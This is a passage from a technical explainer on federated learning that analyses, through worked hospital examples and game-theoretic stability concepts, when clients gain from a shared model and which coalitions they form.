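# Biased shared models in federated learning: whether rational clients stay out, and how clustering responds

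## How a shared model can favour some clients, and why others might stay out

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the people or organisations holding it. These holders, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a coordinator, usually a server, which merges the copies into one shared model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material, but much of it is too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre.

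Every client receives the same model, but their data differ. For some clients, the shared model may perform worse than a local model trained only on their own data. A client that cares only about its own accuracy then has a reason to stay out, or to look for a smaller group of clients with more similar data.

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, analysed that decision with game theory. Their motivating example is a group of hospitals that want to evaluate the same procedure without pooling patient records. Suppose each hospital wants to know its own patients' average recovery time in days. Hospitals A and B have records of 5 patients each, and hospital C has 25. These numbers are unrealistically small for medicine, but they come from a worked example in the paper with three clients, and they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

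### One round of federated averaging

A round starts when the coordinator sends the current shared model to the clients. Each client trains that model further on its own data and returns the result. The coordinator then averages the returned models, counting each client in proportion to its number of samples:

shared model = (n₁ × model₁ + n₂ × model₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here n₁ is the number of samples client 1 holds, and model₁ is the model it sent back. The next round begins from the new shared model.

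The hospitals' model is a single number, the estimated recovery time. Suppose A's records give 9 days, B's give 10 and C's give 13. The shared estimate is (5 × 9 + 5 × 10 + 25 × 13) ÷ 35, which is 12 days. The unweighted average of the three estimates is about 10.7 days. One round is enough, since there is nothing further to train.

Training a neural network takes many rounds. One of the simpler networks that McMahan and colleagues trained, for recognising handwritten digits, has 199,210 parameters, and the coordinator averages each of them separately. Whether this produces a good model can depend on the parameters the networks start from. McMahan and colleagues trained two such networks on 600 images each and averaged them. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training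 set than either network alone. Federated averaging starts every round from one shared model, so the second case applies.

### Variance and bias

Clients' data differ because their users and circumstances differ. One hospital may treat older patients than another, or perform the same procedure slightly differently, and one phone owner may type mostly in slang. McMahan and colleagues listed it as a defining feature of federated learning that the data on one phone reflect one user and so do not represent the population. Clients also hold different amounts of data, because some people use an app far more than others.

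These differences matter because a client's error has two components. Variance is the error that comes from learning on few, noisy samples. Hospital A's five patients, for example, may simply have been lucky. Combining more data reduces variance. Bias is the error that arises because the shared model reflects other clients' data. If A's patients really do recover faster than C's, then C's records pull A's estimate away from the true value for A, and adding more of C's records won't correct that.

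Donahue and Kleinberg measure a client's error as the expected squared gap between its estimate and the true value for its own data. In their example, individual results have a variance of 10 around each client's true average, and the true averages have a variance of 1 across clients. Applying these variances to the three hospitals gives the following errors for each way of grouping them.

| Who trains together | A (5 records) | B (5 records) | C (25 records) |
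|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A with B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| B with C | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

When all three train together, the variance component drops to 0.29 for everyone, because the estimate now rests on 35 records. The bias component is about 1.27 for A and B, and 0.12 for C. Hospital A's error is still well below that of its local model, which was 2, all of it variance. Hospital C had only 0.4 of variance to begin with, and the reduction is slightly smaller than the bias it takes on, so C is slightly better off alone. A and B would also do slightly better as a pair than with C in the group, even though C brings most of the data.

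Whether clients join depends heavily on how much data they have. If all three hospitals hold 5 records, each expects an error of 2 alone, 1.5 in a pair and 1.3 with everyone, so all of them prefer the full group. With 25 records each, the errors are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, so all of them prefer to be alone. The patients differ between hospitals as much as before, so joining adds the same bias, but each hospital has less variance to reduce. Donahue and Kleinberg derive an exact formula for these errors, which can be used to find the break-even number of samples.

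### Two ways a shared model can lean

A shared model can favour the clients with the most data, because they weigh more in the average. In the recovery-time example, the shared estimate of 12 days is one day from C's own figure and three days from A's. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, describe a small client's model as "torqued" by the presence of a large client, and note that the larger of two clients in the same group has the lower expected error.

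In the table, C is the only hospital that would do better alone, even though it has by far the lowest error in the full group. A, a small client, gets a shared model that mostly describes C's patients, but still gains from joining because its own local model is so poor. Whether a client gains depends on how the shared model compares with its local model, and a client with a lot of data has a good local model.

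A shared model can also favour clients whose data are typical, even when all clients are the same size. Suppose that all three hospitals have the same number of records, and that recovery takes 9 days at A and B but 15 at C, a specialist centre that receives the frailest patients. The shared estimate is 11 days, which is two days off for A and B and four days off for C. The unusual hospital is therefore the most likely to leave, whatever its size, provided that its own records are good enough to rely on.

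A hospital may not know that it is unusual. Donahue and Kleinberg assume that each client knows how many samples it has, but nothing about how far its true average lies from the others'. The errors in the table are therefore expectations over all the hospitals that A, B or C might turn out to be. Donahue and Kleinberg caution that a client whose true average happens to lie far from the rest might have a much higher error than expected. Their theory is informative about clients that leave and have plenty of data, but much less so about atypical clients, for which one has to measure the errors client by client.

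### Organisations and phones

Not every client can make this comparison. In their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) separate two settings. In the "cross-silo" setting, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals or banks, or data centres in different places. There are typically between 2 and 100 clients, which are almost always available, and the coordinator can identify each one. In the "cross-device" setting, the clients are phones or other devices, up to ten billion of them. The coordinator cannot address a particular device, each device will probably take part only once in a training task, and 5% or more of the devices in any round are likely to drop out. Google's phone keyboard is the best-known example.

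The analysis of voluntary participation fits federations of organisations much better than federations of phones, although the formulas are the same for both. A phone takes part when it is charging, idle and on free wi-fi, which has little to do with whether the shared model suits its owner. Most owners presumably don't know how well a model trained on their phone alone would perform. A hospital, by contrast, can train a local model, test the shared one against it, and negotiate. Coalitions also need members that stay and that the coordinator can recognise.

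Organisations also have other reasons to stay out. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such federations, including clinicians, engineers and managers. They report that adoption remains limited. Interviewees cited doubts about model performance, but also trust between the parties, privacy law and lack of awareness. The most common failure points were negotiations over infrastructure cost, privacy and incentives. A theory based only on prediction error therefore leaves out other factors in an organisation's decision, which may matter more.

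### Choosing a coalition

Even if error is all that matters, a hospital must choose between joining everyone, training alone, and training with some of the others. With three hospitals, each has four possible groups to choose from, counting itself alone, and with twenty, each has more than half a million. A hospital also cannot simply pick its favourite group, because the others are choosing too. In the table, C would most like to train with one of the small hospitals, but the small hospitals would rather train with each other.

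Game theorists call this situation a hedonic game. The players divide into coalitions, and each player cares only about who is in its own coalition. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, trace the idea to work by Drèze and Greenberg in 1980. It suits federated learning because a client's error depends only on whose models go into the average it receives. However, Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, notes that the hedonic assumption fails when coalitions compete with one another or share limited capacity. If A and C compete for the same patients, A may well care how good C's model is even if they don't train together.

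A partition divides all the players into coalitions, and the grand coalition is the coalition of everyone. The central question about a partition is whether it would last, which can be defined precisely in several ways. We can test the partition in which B trains with C and A is alone against each definition.

The weakest requirement is individual rationality, which means that no member of a coalition would do better with its local model. The coalition of B and C meets this requirement, since B's error falls from 2 to 1.72 and C's from 0.4 to 0.39. The grand coalition does not, because C would do better alone.

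A partition is Nash stable if no client gains by moving on its own, either to another existing coalition or to train alone. The partition that pairs B with C is not Nash stable because A would cut its error from 2 to 1.55 by joining them, and B and C cannot refuse under this definition. Since training alone is one of the permitted moves, every Nash stable partition is also individually rational.

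Individual stability lets the members of a coalition veto newcomers. Hasan wants this veto because a newcomer changes the coalition's model and may harm the clients already there. A partition is individually stable if no client can gain by moving alone to a coalition whose members would all accept it. C can now keep A out, since A's arrival would raise C's error from 0.39 to 0.41. The partition is still unstable, because B can gain by leaving C to join A, and A would accept it. C cannot prevent this, because clients may always leave, even if doing so harms those they leave behind. Donahue and Kleinberg make the same assumption about who may move.

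A partition is core stable if no group of clients would all gain by leaving together to form their own coalition. Here A and B would both gain, so the partition is not core stable either.

The partition that passes every test is A with B, and C alone. It is the only one of the possible partitions that does.

Every Nash stable partition is individually stable, because the veto in individual stability can only rule moves out. Nash stability and core stability do not imply each other. A client may want to join a coalition whose members would lose by it, which breaks Nash stability but not core stability. Or several clients may gain nothing by moving one at a time but gain by leaving together, which breaks core stability but not Nash stability.

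There may also be no stable partition at all. Aziz and Savani's chapter in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (edited by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three players, who all prefer any pair to being alone and being alone to the full group. Player 1 would rather pair with 2 than with 3, player 2 with 3 than with 1, and player 3 with 1 than with 2. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather pair with the player left out, who would also prefer that to being alone, so no partition is stable. We therefore can't assume that a stable grouping of clients exists in federated learning without proving it.

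### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Stability depends on each client's own error, but a regional health authority might care more about the total error across its hospitals. A stable partition need not have the lowest total. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) calculate the total by adding up the clients' errors, each weighted by its number of samples. For the three hospitals, the total is 30 if everyone trains alone, 28.3 if B trains with C, 25.7 for the grand coalition, and 25 if A trains with B.

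The price of anarchy is the total for the worst stable partition divided by the total for the best partition, stable or not. It is never below 1, and a value of 1 means that self-interest does not raise the total. It is 1 for the three hospitals because their only stable partition also has the lowest total.

The price of stability makes the same comparison with the best stable partition. The two prices can differ widely. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, studies users who split the cost of network links. Suppose ten users need the same connection and can build it with a link that costs 1 or a link that costs 10. If all ten use the expensive link, each pays 1. Anyone who switched alone to the cheap link would pay its full cost, also 1, so nobody gains by switching. This outcome is stable but costs ten times as much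 as the best one, so the price of anarchy is 10. Sharing the cheap link is also stable, so the price of stability is 1.

Anshelevich and colleagues argue that the price of anarchy suits situations with essentially no mediator, while the price of stability suits those where a protocol proposes a solution that each participant can accept or abandon. A federation's coordinator could propose a grouping to its clients in the same way.

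## Theory: when a client does better with its own model

A coordinator that proposes a grouping has to know which clients would do better alone. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) listed this as an open question, though the extremes were clear. A shared model does better when clients have little data and their data are alike, while local models do better when the same input calls for a different answer at each client. For cases in between, the usual tools of learning theory give upper bounds on error, which can't settle the choice because the option with the worse bound may still be more accurate. Donahue and Kleinberg therefore calculate exact errors for a task simple enough to allow this, in which each client estimates a single average, such as a hospital's mean recovery time.

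### What each client knows

Client j has a true value θⱼ (the hospital's real average recovery time) and a noise level, which is the variance of individual patients around that average. The model treats both as random draws from one distribution common to all clients. It makes no assumption about the shape of that distribution and uses only two summary numbers:

- μe is the average noise level. In the hospital example it is 10, so a patient's recovery time typically lies about 3.2 days from the hospital's average.
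- σ² is the variance of the true values across clients. In the example it is 1, so a hospital's true average typically lies about one day from the average over all hospitals.

A client knows how many samples each client holds, and it knows μe and σ² approximately. It does not know whether its data are unusually noisy or how far its true value lies from the others'. Every error below is therefore an expectation over these unknowns.

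### The two errors

A client that trains alone averages its n samples, whose noise has average variance μe, so its expected squared error is μe/n. With μe = 10, that is 2 for a hospital with 5 records and 0.4 for one with 25.

Now suppose the client joins a coalition that holds N samples in total. The shared estimate gives client i's estimate a weight of nᵢ/N. Its distance from client j's true value has two parts:

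distance = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) × (sampling error of client i) + Σ_(i≠j) (nᵢ/N) × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

The first part is the variance. Client i's sampling error has variance μe/nᵢ and a squared weight of nᵢ²/N², so it contributes μe × nᵢ/N². The contributions of all members add up to μe/N, which is the same for everyone in the coalition.

The second part is the bias component. Each of the other true values enters with weight nᵢ/N, and client j's own true value enters with everything that is left, (N − nⱼ)/N. The true values are independent and each has variance σ², so the squared weights add up:

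error of client j = μe/N + σ² × [Σ_(i≠j) nᵢ² + (N − nⱼ)²] / N²

In the coalition of all three hospitals, B has a weight of 1/7 and C has 5/7. Their sum, 6/7, is the coefficient on A's own true value in A's error, so A's bias is (1 + 25 + 36)/49, or about 1.27. The same calculation for C gives (1 + 1 + 4)/49, or about 0.12.

As a coalition grows, the bracketed term Σnᵢ² becomes small relative to N² when many clients share the weight, because their differences partly cancel. The other term, (N − nⱼ)², does not, because it reflects client j's own distance from the population, which additional members do not reduce.

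### Clients of equal size

If M clients hold n samples each, the formula simplifies to μe/(Mn) + σ² × (M − 1)/M. The same expression is easier to interpret in this form:

error = σ² + (μe/n − σ²)/M

With M = 1 this is the local error, μe/n. As M grows, it approaches σ², the error a client would have if it used the exact population average in place of its own. Each additional member therefore moves the error from μe/n towards σ², which is an improvement if and only if μe/n is larger than σ², that is, if n < μe/σ². Donahue and Kleinberg prove the same result by differentiating the error with respect to M.

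The threshold μe/σ² is the noise-to-bias ratio. In the hospital example it is 10 records.

| Records per client | Alone | Two clients | Three clients | Very many clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |

The number of clients affects how much each one gains or loses, but not whether it gains or loses. Hospitals with 25 records lose by pairing up and would lose more in a group of a thousand. The first partner accounts for half of the possible gain or loss. The threshold depends on the task. It would be 20 records if the hospitals' true averages varied half as much (σ² = 0.5), and 5 if patients varied half as much.

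### Clients of different sizes

The previous section gave the errors for hospitals with 5, 5 and 25 records. Splitting these errors into their two components shows where they come from. The table covers every partition because A and B are interchangeable.

| Coalition | Client | Variance | Bias | Total | Error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | A or B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B with C | B | 0.33 | 1.39 | 1.72 | 2 |
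| B with C | C | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| All three | A or B | 0.29 | 1.27 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All three | C | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

Client C has the lowest error in the grand coalition but is the only member that would leave, because joining lowers its variance by 0.11 and raises its bias by 0.12.

When sizes differ, comparing a client's own sample count with μe/σ² is no longer enough. Setting the shared-model error below μe/n and simplifying gives a more general condition. Let m be the number of samples that the other members hold between them, and let a be their average size, weighted by samples (Σnᵢ²/m). A client with n samples does better in the coalition than alone if

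n × (m + a) / (n + m) < μe/σ²

For C, the other members hold m = 10 samples with a = 5, so the left-hand side is 25 × 15/35, or about 10.7. This is slightly above 10, so C leaves. For A, m is 30 and a is about 21.7, so the left-hand side is about 7.4 and A stays.

A client can hold fewer samples than the noise-to-bias ratio, μe/σ², and still lose by joining. In an example from Donahue and Kleinberg with the same parameters and clients of 1, 8 and 15 samples, the client with 8 samples has an error of 1.253 in the group of three and 1.25 alone, because the client with 15 samples dominates the average. A client can also hold far more samples than the ratio and still gain, as C does when it pairs with B. The ratio determines the outcome only when all clients are on the same side of it. If every client holds more samples than the ratio, each does worse in any coalition than alone, and if every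 client holds fewer, each does better.

With two clients, the left-hand side is 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) for both, so they always agree on whether their coalition is worth having. For 5 and 25 records the value is 8.3, so both gain, even if the larger one gains little. One member can want to leave while another wants to stay only in a coalition of at least three.

### The largest client is the first to want to leave

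C's position in the example is one case of a general rule. In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if any member of a coalition would rather train alone, so would every member with at least as many samples.

The condition above gives a short way to see this. Take a smaller member j and a larger member k of the same coalition, and subtract j's left-hand side from k's. Up to a positive factor, the difference is

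(nₖ − nⱼ) × [(N − nⱼ − nₖ)² + Σ nᵢ²], where the sum runs over the remaining members.

The bracket is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and the larger member's value is at least as large as the smaller member's. If j's value exceeds μe/σ², k's does too. In the example with 1, 8 and 15 samples, the client with 8 wants to leave, so the client with 15 must want to as well. Its error is 0.670 in the group and 0.667 alone.

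If the model's assumptions hold, a coordinator can therefore tell whether a coalition is individually rational by checking only its largest member. This makes the check considerably simpler in a federation with dozens of organisations.

If a client would rather train alone than join a given coalition, so would any larger client. For instance, a hospital would also want to join the coalition of A and B if it had fewer than 20 records, but not if it had more. This pattern doesn't determine which groups last after a large client leaves, because that depends on every client's alternatives.

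### How unequal the errors inside a coalition can be

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, ask how far apart the errors of two members can be, and consider two standards of fairness. If a hospital has few records because it has always lacked resources, a fair arrangement would give it an error close to everyone else's, which they call egalitarian fairness. If it has few records because it made less effort to collect them, it might be fairer for errors to reflect contributions, which they call proportional fairness. The baseline for proportional fairness is that a client with c times the samples has 1/c of the error, exactly as when every client trains alone.

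For the egalitarian standard, they prove that if the largest member has at most c times μe/σ² samples, no member's error exceeds 2c + 1 times another's. They first show that the error ratio between two members is highest when they have no other partners, and that it rises as the larger one grows and the smaller one shrinks. In the extreme, the shared model is the large client's local model. The large client, with n samples, then has error μe/n. The small client's error is μe/n + 2σ², where 2σ² is the expected squared distance between two independent true values. The ratio is 1 + 2σ²n/μe, which equals 2c + 1 when n is c times μe/σ². Some examples come arbitrarily close to this limit, so tightening it would require further assumptions.

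The limit rises with the size of the largest client. For the hospitals with 5, 5 and 25 records, c is 2.5 and the limit is 6, while the actual ratio in the grand coalition is 3.8. When a client with 100 samples joins a client with one, the limit is 21 and the errors are 0.099 and 2.06, a ratio of almost 21. Both clients still gain, because their errors alone would be 0.1 and 10. A very unequal coalition can therefore greatly help the client with the larger error.

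Proportional fairness is more directly related to a client's decision to join. In the paper's worked example, a client with 6 samples shares a model with one larger client, again with μe = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Larger client's samples | Small client's error | Large client's error | Ratio of errors | Limit (2c + 1) | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 | 0.491 | 3.19 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
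| 40 | 1.73 | 0.251 | 6.89 | 9 | 6.67 |

When the larger client has 20 samples, the small client's error is lower than proportionality would imply, and both clients do better than they would alone. With 30 samples, the errors are exactly proportional and both clients are indifferent. With 40, the small client's error is higher than proportionality would imply, and both would rather train alone.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove half of this pattern for coalitions of any size. In every individually rational coalition, the ratio of a smaller member's error to a larger member's is at most the ratio of the larger member's size to the smaller's. They show that if the smaller client's error is higher than this, the larger client must have enough samples to prefer leaving. Individual rationality therefore adds a second limit, which doesn't depend on μe or σ² and is often the tighter of the two. If clients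 can leave freely, a coalition that widens the relative gap between small and large members will not last.

The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. In the grand coalition of clients with 5, 5 and 25 records, the ratio of errors is 3.8 and the ratio of sizes is 5, so the coalition meets the proportional standard, but C still wants to leave. A fair-looking distribution of errors therefore doesn't show that a federation's members are better off for having joined.

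### What an average over positions hides

The bias formula can be used to check how much depends on a client's unknown position. If d is the distance between a client's true value and the average over all clients, the term (N − nⱼ)² × σ²/N² becomes (N − nⱼ)² × d²/N², and the rest of the formula stays the same.

When three hospitals have 5 records each, a hospital's error in the grand coalition is 0.89 + 0.44 × d², where d is the distance in days between its true average and the overall one. The expected error is 1.33, well below the local error of 2, but a hospital with d above 1.6 would do better alone. If the true averages follow a bell curve, this applies to about one hospital in nine. For C, with 25 records, the error is 0.33 + 0.08 × d², which is below the local error of 0.4 as long as d is less than about 0.95. On the same bell curve, C has roughly a two-thirds chance of gaining from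 joining. Its expected error is still lower if it leaves, because its losses in the remaining cases outweigh those gains.

So the threshold is correct for a client that knows nothing about its position, but it predicts poorly which individual clients gain. In practice, a client can learn something about its position from its own records, though a small client can't learn much. With 5 records, a hospital's estimate is typically off by 1.4 days, which is more than the one-day spread it is trying to detect. With 25 records, the typical error is 0.6 days, so a larger hospital has a better chance of noticing that it is unusual.

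Other work drops this assumption and lets clients learn which other clients resemble them. *Collaborative Algorithms for Online Personalized Mean Estimation* (2022) studies agents that receive samples over time and belong to classes with the same mean. The agents start with an optimistic view of who is in their class, so their early estimates are biased and have a larger error than those of an agent working alone. But the lone agent's estimate has much higher variance and improves very slowly, and the collaborating agents reach an accurate estimate much sooner. In the experiments, the classes had means of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and agents in the class with mean 0.8, the easiest to distinguish from the others, reached an accurate estimate first.

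*Computationally Efficient Laplacian CL-colME* (2026) studies the same problem when each agent exchanges information with only some of the others and doesn't know how many classes there are or which agents belong to them. Both works assume that some agents have exactly the same mean. In Donahue and Kleinberg's model, each client has its own true value, so even a well-chosen partner adds some bias.

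### What if μe and σ² are only roughly known?

Donahue and Kleinberg assume that clients know the two parameters approximately, and argue that this is a weak requirement because many results depend only on whether a client is above or below μe/σ². That is fair for clients far from the threshold, such as Hospital A, which would stay in the grand coalition at any ratio above 7.4. C's decision is much more fragile, since it would also stay if the ratio were 11 instead of 10. A handful of hospitals would probably also struggle to estimate σ² well, because each supplies only one noisy observation of a true value.

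Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, point out that with labelled data one can train both the shared model and the local models, measure their errors on test data, and keep whichever is better, without knowing beforehand how different the clients are. However, clients must take part in the training before they can decide whether it was worthwhile. They also need a way to measure a model's quality, which is difficult for tasks without labels, such as estimating an average. Chen and colleagues leave the estimation of client differences in that setting as an open problem.

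### Other measures of error

Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and penalises large errors heavily. Donahue and Kleinberg acknowledge that using it is a choice. A hospital that plans its beds around expected recovery times might well care more about underestimates.

The basic trade-off also holds for other losses, but the exact threshold does not. Chen and colleagues analyse losses that are smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which include logistic regression under suitable conditions. They measure the differences between clients by R², the average squared distance of the clients' ideal models from their mean. Federated averaging has an error of order 1/N + R², and local training has an error of order m/N. N is the total number of samples and m is here the number of clients, so m/N is one over the average number of samples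 per client.

In the worst case, no algorithm can improve by more than a constant factor on federated averaging when R² is below m/N, or on local training when R² is above m/N. This is essentially the same comparison as σ² against μe/n.

However, the result requires clients of similar size and ignores constant factors, which Chen and colleagues call crucial in practice. In the hospital example, constants could easily determine whether a client with between 5 and 25 records does better with its own model. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that a threshold exists in general than for locating one.

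*Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel, 2026) studies clients that use the model's predictions to solve optimisation problems, and measures the quality of the resulting decisions rather than squared error. Joining is attractive for a client when the statistical advantage of more data exceeds a penalty for how far its own decision problem differs from the average one.

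This penalty can be large even when clients are almost identical. Suppose two clients must each buy at least one unit in total of two supplies, and no more than one unit of either. The first supply is slightly cheaper for one client, and the second is slightly cheaper for the other. Each client does best by buying only its cheaper supply, so their best decisions are opposites however small the price difference. If the set of permitted decisions has a smoothly curved boundary instead of corners, the best decisions move closer together as the prices do, and the penalty vanishes. The spread of the clients' true values is therefore not always a good measure of the penalty for sharing a model.

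Client size has the same effect as in the simpler model. Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel simulated 20 clients, half of which had a tenth as many samples as the rest, and found that the clients with more data switched to local training at lower levels of difference between clients. When clients could blend the shared and local models, those with little data gave the shared model an average weight of 0.67 in one type of problem, compared with 0.43 for clients with more data.

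### Models with many parameters

Donahue and Kleinberg extend their results from averages to linear regression, which a hospital might use to predict recovery time from D patient characteristics. If the characteristics follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected local error is μe × D/(n − D − 1). When the number of samples n is much larger than D, this is close to μe × D/n, and all the earlier results hold with μe multiplied by D and σ² replaced by the combined spread of the coefficients.

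The approximation makes local training look better than it is, especially for clients with few records. With 10 characteristics, the approximation is off by about 1% at 1,000 records. At 25 records, the exact local error is almost 80% higher than the approximate one, and at 11 or fewer the exact formula gives no finite error. For clients of equal size, the exact formula raises the threshold by D + 1 samples.

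Donahue and Kleinberg consider the condition reasonable for most cases of model fitting, but that is hard to accept for the best-known uses of federated learning. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) notes that phone-keyboard models have hundreds of samples per user on average, while the pseudo-dimension of the model class (a measure of its flexibility) is in the millions. The standard bound on a local model's error is then uninformative.

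*Federated Asymptotics* (2021) models clients that each have fewer samples than the problem has dimensions. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) defines a client's "federation gain" as the lowest error it could guarantee from its own data divided by its error with the shared model. A client with far fewer samples than dimensions can't learn anything meaningful alone, but it can get a reasonable model by joining, even though the other clients differ from it. The gain shrinks as these differences grow, and it jumps once the clients' combined samples pass a critical number, which grows slightly faster than the number of dimensions.

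Donahue and Kleinberg (2023) argue that their formulas may hold beyond the cases they prove, because error often falls as a power of the number of samples in larger models too. This supports the form of the variance component, but it is not evidence about the bias component, which matters just as much to a client's decision to leave. The formulas also omit what a federation adds to training, such as techniques for privacy and robustness. Kairouz and colleagues note that these techniques can make local models relatively stronger, particularly for atypical clients.

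## Theory: the groups clients form when they can choose

Which coalitions last depends on every client's alternatives, and each client's move changes the others' options. Clients may keep regrouping indefinitely, like the three players who always have a reason to re-pair. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017) includes games with no core stable partition, even though each player rates a coalition by the average value it places on the members. In a federation, every regrouping means training new models, so a coordinator needs to know whether any grouping would last. Any guarantee that one would must come from how clients' errors depend on their partners.

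### When every client is on the same side of the threshold

If every client holds more than μe/σ² samples, each gets its lowest error by training alone. Donahue and Kleinberg conclude that the only core stable partition is then the one in which all clients train alone, however their sample sizes vary.

If no client holds more than μe/σ² samples, the grand coalition is core stable. When all clients are the same size, this is because each additional member lowers everyone's error. When there are two sizes, a small client still gains from every additional member, small or large, so its error is lowest in the grand coalition and it would not join a breakaway group. Only large clients could break away, and they do better with the small clients than without them.

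Suppose that two hospitals have 3 records each and two have 9 each, with the threshold still at 10. The larger two each have an error of 1.11 alone, 1.06 when paired with each other and 0.98 in the grand coalition. The smaller two each have 3.33 alone, 2.17 when paired with each other and 1.48 in the grand coalition. All four do better in the grand coalition than in either of the other arrangements, so none has a reason to leave.

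In *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, Donahue and Kleinberg extend this result to any number of sizes. They also show that the only stable partition puts all clients together if every client holds at most a third of the threshold and at least one has partners who together hold no more than that.

### Small clients together with large ones

Clients' interests diverge when some are below the threshold and others above it. Donahue and Kleinberg analyse the case where clients come in exactly two sizes. A small client always gains when another small client joins its coalition. A large client always loses when another large client joins, because it has little variance left to reduce and takes on more bias. Small clients help a large one at first, but too many of them outweigh it in the average. This is why hospital C gains from one small partner but loses from two.

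Donahue and Kleinberg prove that an individually stable partition always exists in this case by giving a procedure that finds one. The procedure starts with all the small clients in one coalition and adds large clients one at a time, as long as the large members do at least as well as they would alone. If the small clients' error is then higher than it would be without any large members, the procedure removes the large clients, and each trains alone.

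The result is stable because no client can do better by changing groups. A small client that left would lose its small partners. If another large client tried to join, either it would do worse inside the coalition than alone or the small clients would refuse it. Two large clients would both do worse paired than alone.

For the three hospitals, the procedure starts with A and B together. C would have a slightly higher error with them than alone, so it stays out, which gives the stable partition found earlier. If C had 15 records, it would join, because its error would fall from 0.67 to 0.64. The error of A and B would also fall, from 1.5 to 1.44. If C had 20 records, all three hospitals would be indifferent to C joining. A and B would be worse off if a hospital with 25 records joined them.

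### A stable partition that a group can still break

Individual stability only covers moves by one client at a time. Donahue and Kleinberg show with an example that several clients may still gain by leaving together. They set μe to 100 and σ² to 1, so the threshold is 100 samples. The example has 70 small clients with 11 samples each and at least seven large clients with 106 each.

| Coalition | Error of a small client | Error of a large client |
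|---|---|---|
| 70 small | 1.1156 | – |
| 70 small, 3 large | 1.1073 | 0.9327 |
| 70 small, 4 large | 1.1028 | 0.9437 |
| 68 small, 4 large | 1.1053 | 0.9431 |
| 1 large, alone | – | 0.9434 |

The procedure stops at three large clients because, with a fourth, each large member would do slightly worse than alone. The remaining large clients train alone. But four of them could form a new coalition with 68 of the small clients, and all 72 would gain. The small clients would have four large partners instead of three. The large clients can accept this because having two fewer small clients gives each of them slightly more weight in the average.

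The gains are only about 0.2% for the small clients and 0.03% for the large ones, so a real federation seems unlikely to reorganise for them. The example also doesn't rule out a stable partition. With seven large clients, one partition puts 68 small and 4 large clients together, the other 2 small clients with 2 large ones, and the last large client alone. By the error formula, no group of clients would all gain by leaving this partition. Donahue and Kleinberg leave open whether a core stable partition always exists when clients can have any number of samples.

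### More than two sizes

The existence proof covers only two client sizes, but real organisations vary more than that. Donahue and Kleinberg write that stability is much harder to analyse when sizes are arbitrary, and their second paper mostly studies total error instead. It includes one example, with clients of 1, 8 and 15 samples and a threshold of 10, in which the outcome differs from what the threshold suggests.

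| Who trains together | 1 sample | 8 samples | 15 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1.25 | 0.667 |
| 1 with 8 | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 |
| 1 with 15 | 2.382 | 1.25 | 0.633 |
| 8 with 15 | 10 | 1.285 | 0.677 |
| All three | 1.834 | 1.253 | 0.670 |

The clients with 8 and 15 samples would each most like to pair with the client that has one sample, because its data reduces their variance a little and has almost no weight in the average. The one-sample client would most like all three to train together, but the other two would leave that group. Its next choice is to pair with the 15-sample client, so those two train together and the 8-sample client trains alone. This is the only individually stable partition.

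The client with the most data therefore ends up in a coalition and a client below the threshold ends up alone, even though in any given coalition the member with the most data is the first to want to leave.

Checking every partition is only possible for small federations, because there are about 52 trillion ways to partition 20 clients. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) avoids this search by starting from a graph of which clients benefit which others. The method looks for a coalition in which every member gets the best model available to it, removes those clients, redraws the graph for the rest and repeats. Clients in the first coalition have no reason to leave, because the remaining clients can't offer them a better model.

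The same idea works for the hospitals with 5, 5 and 25 records, where A and B are each other's best option. But it fails for the clients with 1, 8 and 15 samples if their models are simply averaged, because each has a different favourite coalition. Payments between clients are another way to guarantee stability. Hasan (2021), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning*, proves that a Nash stable partition always exists if each client's gain is the sum of one amount per partner, and both clients in a pair receive the same amount for being together.

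### A game in which clients know how they differ

In all of these results, a client knows how much data it has but not how unusual the data are. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, analyse nearly the opposite situation. Their m clients each hold n samples but have different data means, and each client knows its own mean, μᵢ. The means are evenly spaced, with neighbouring means Δ apart.

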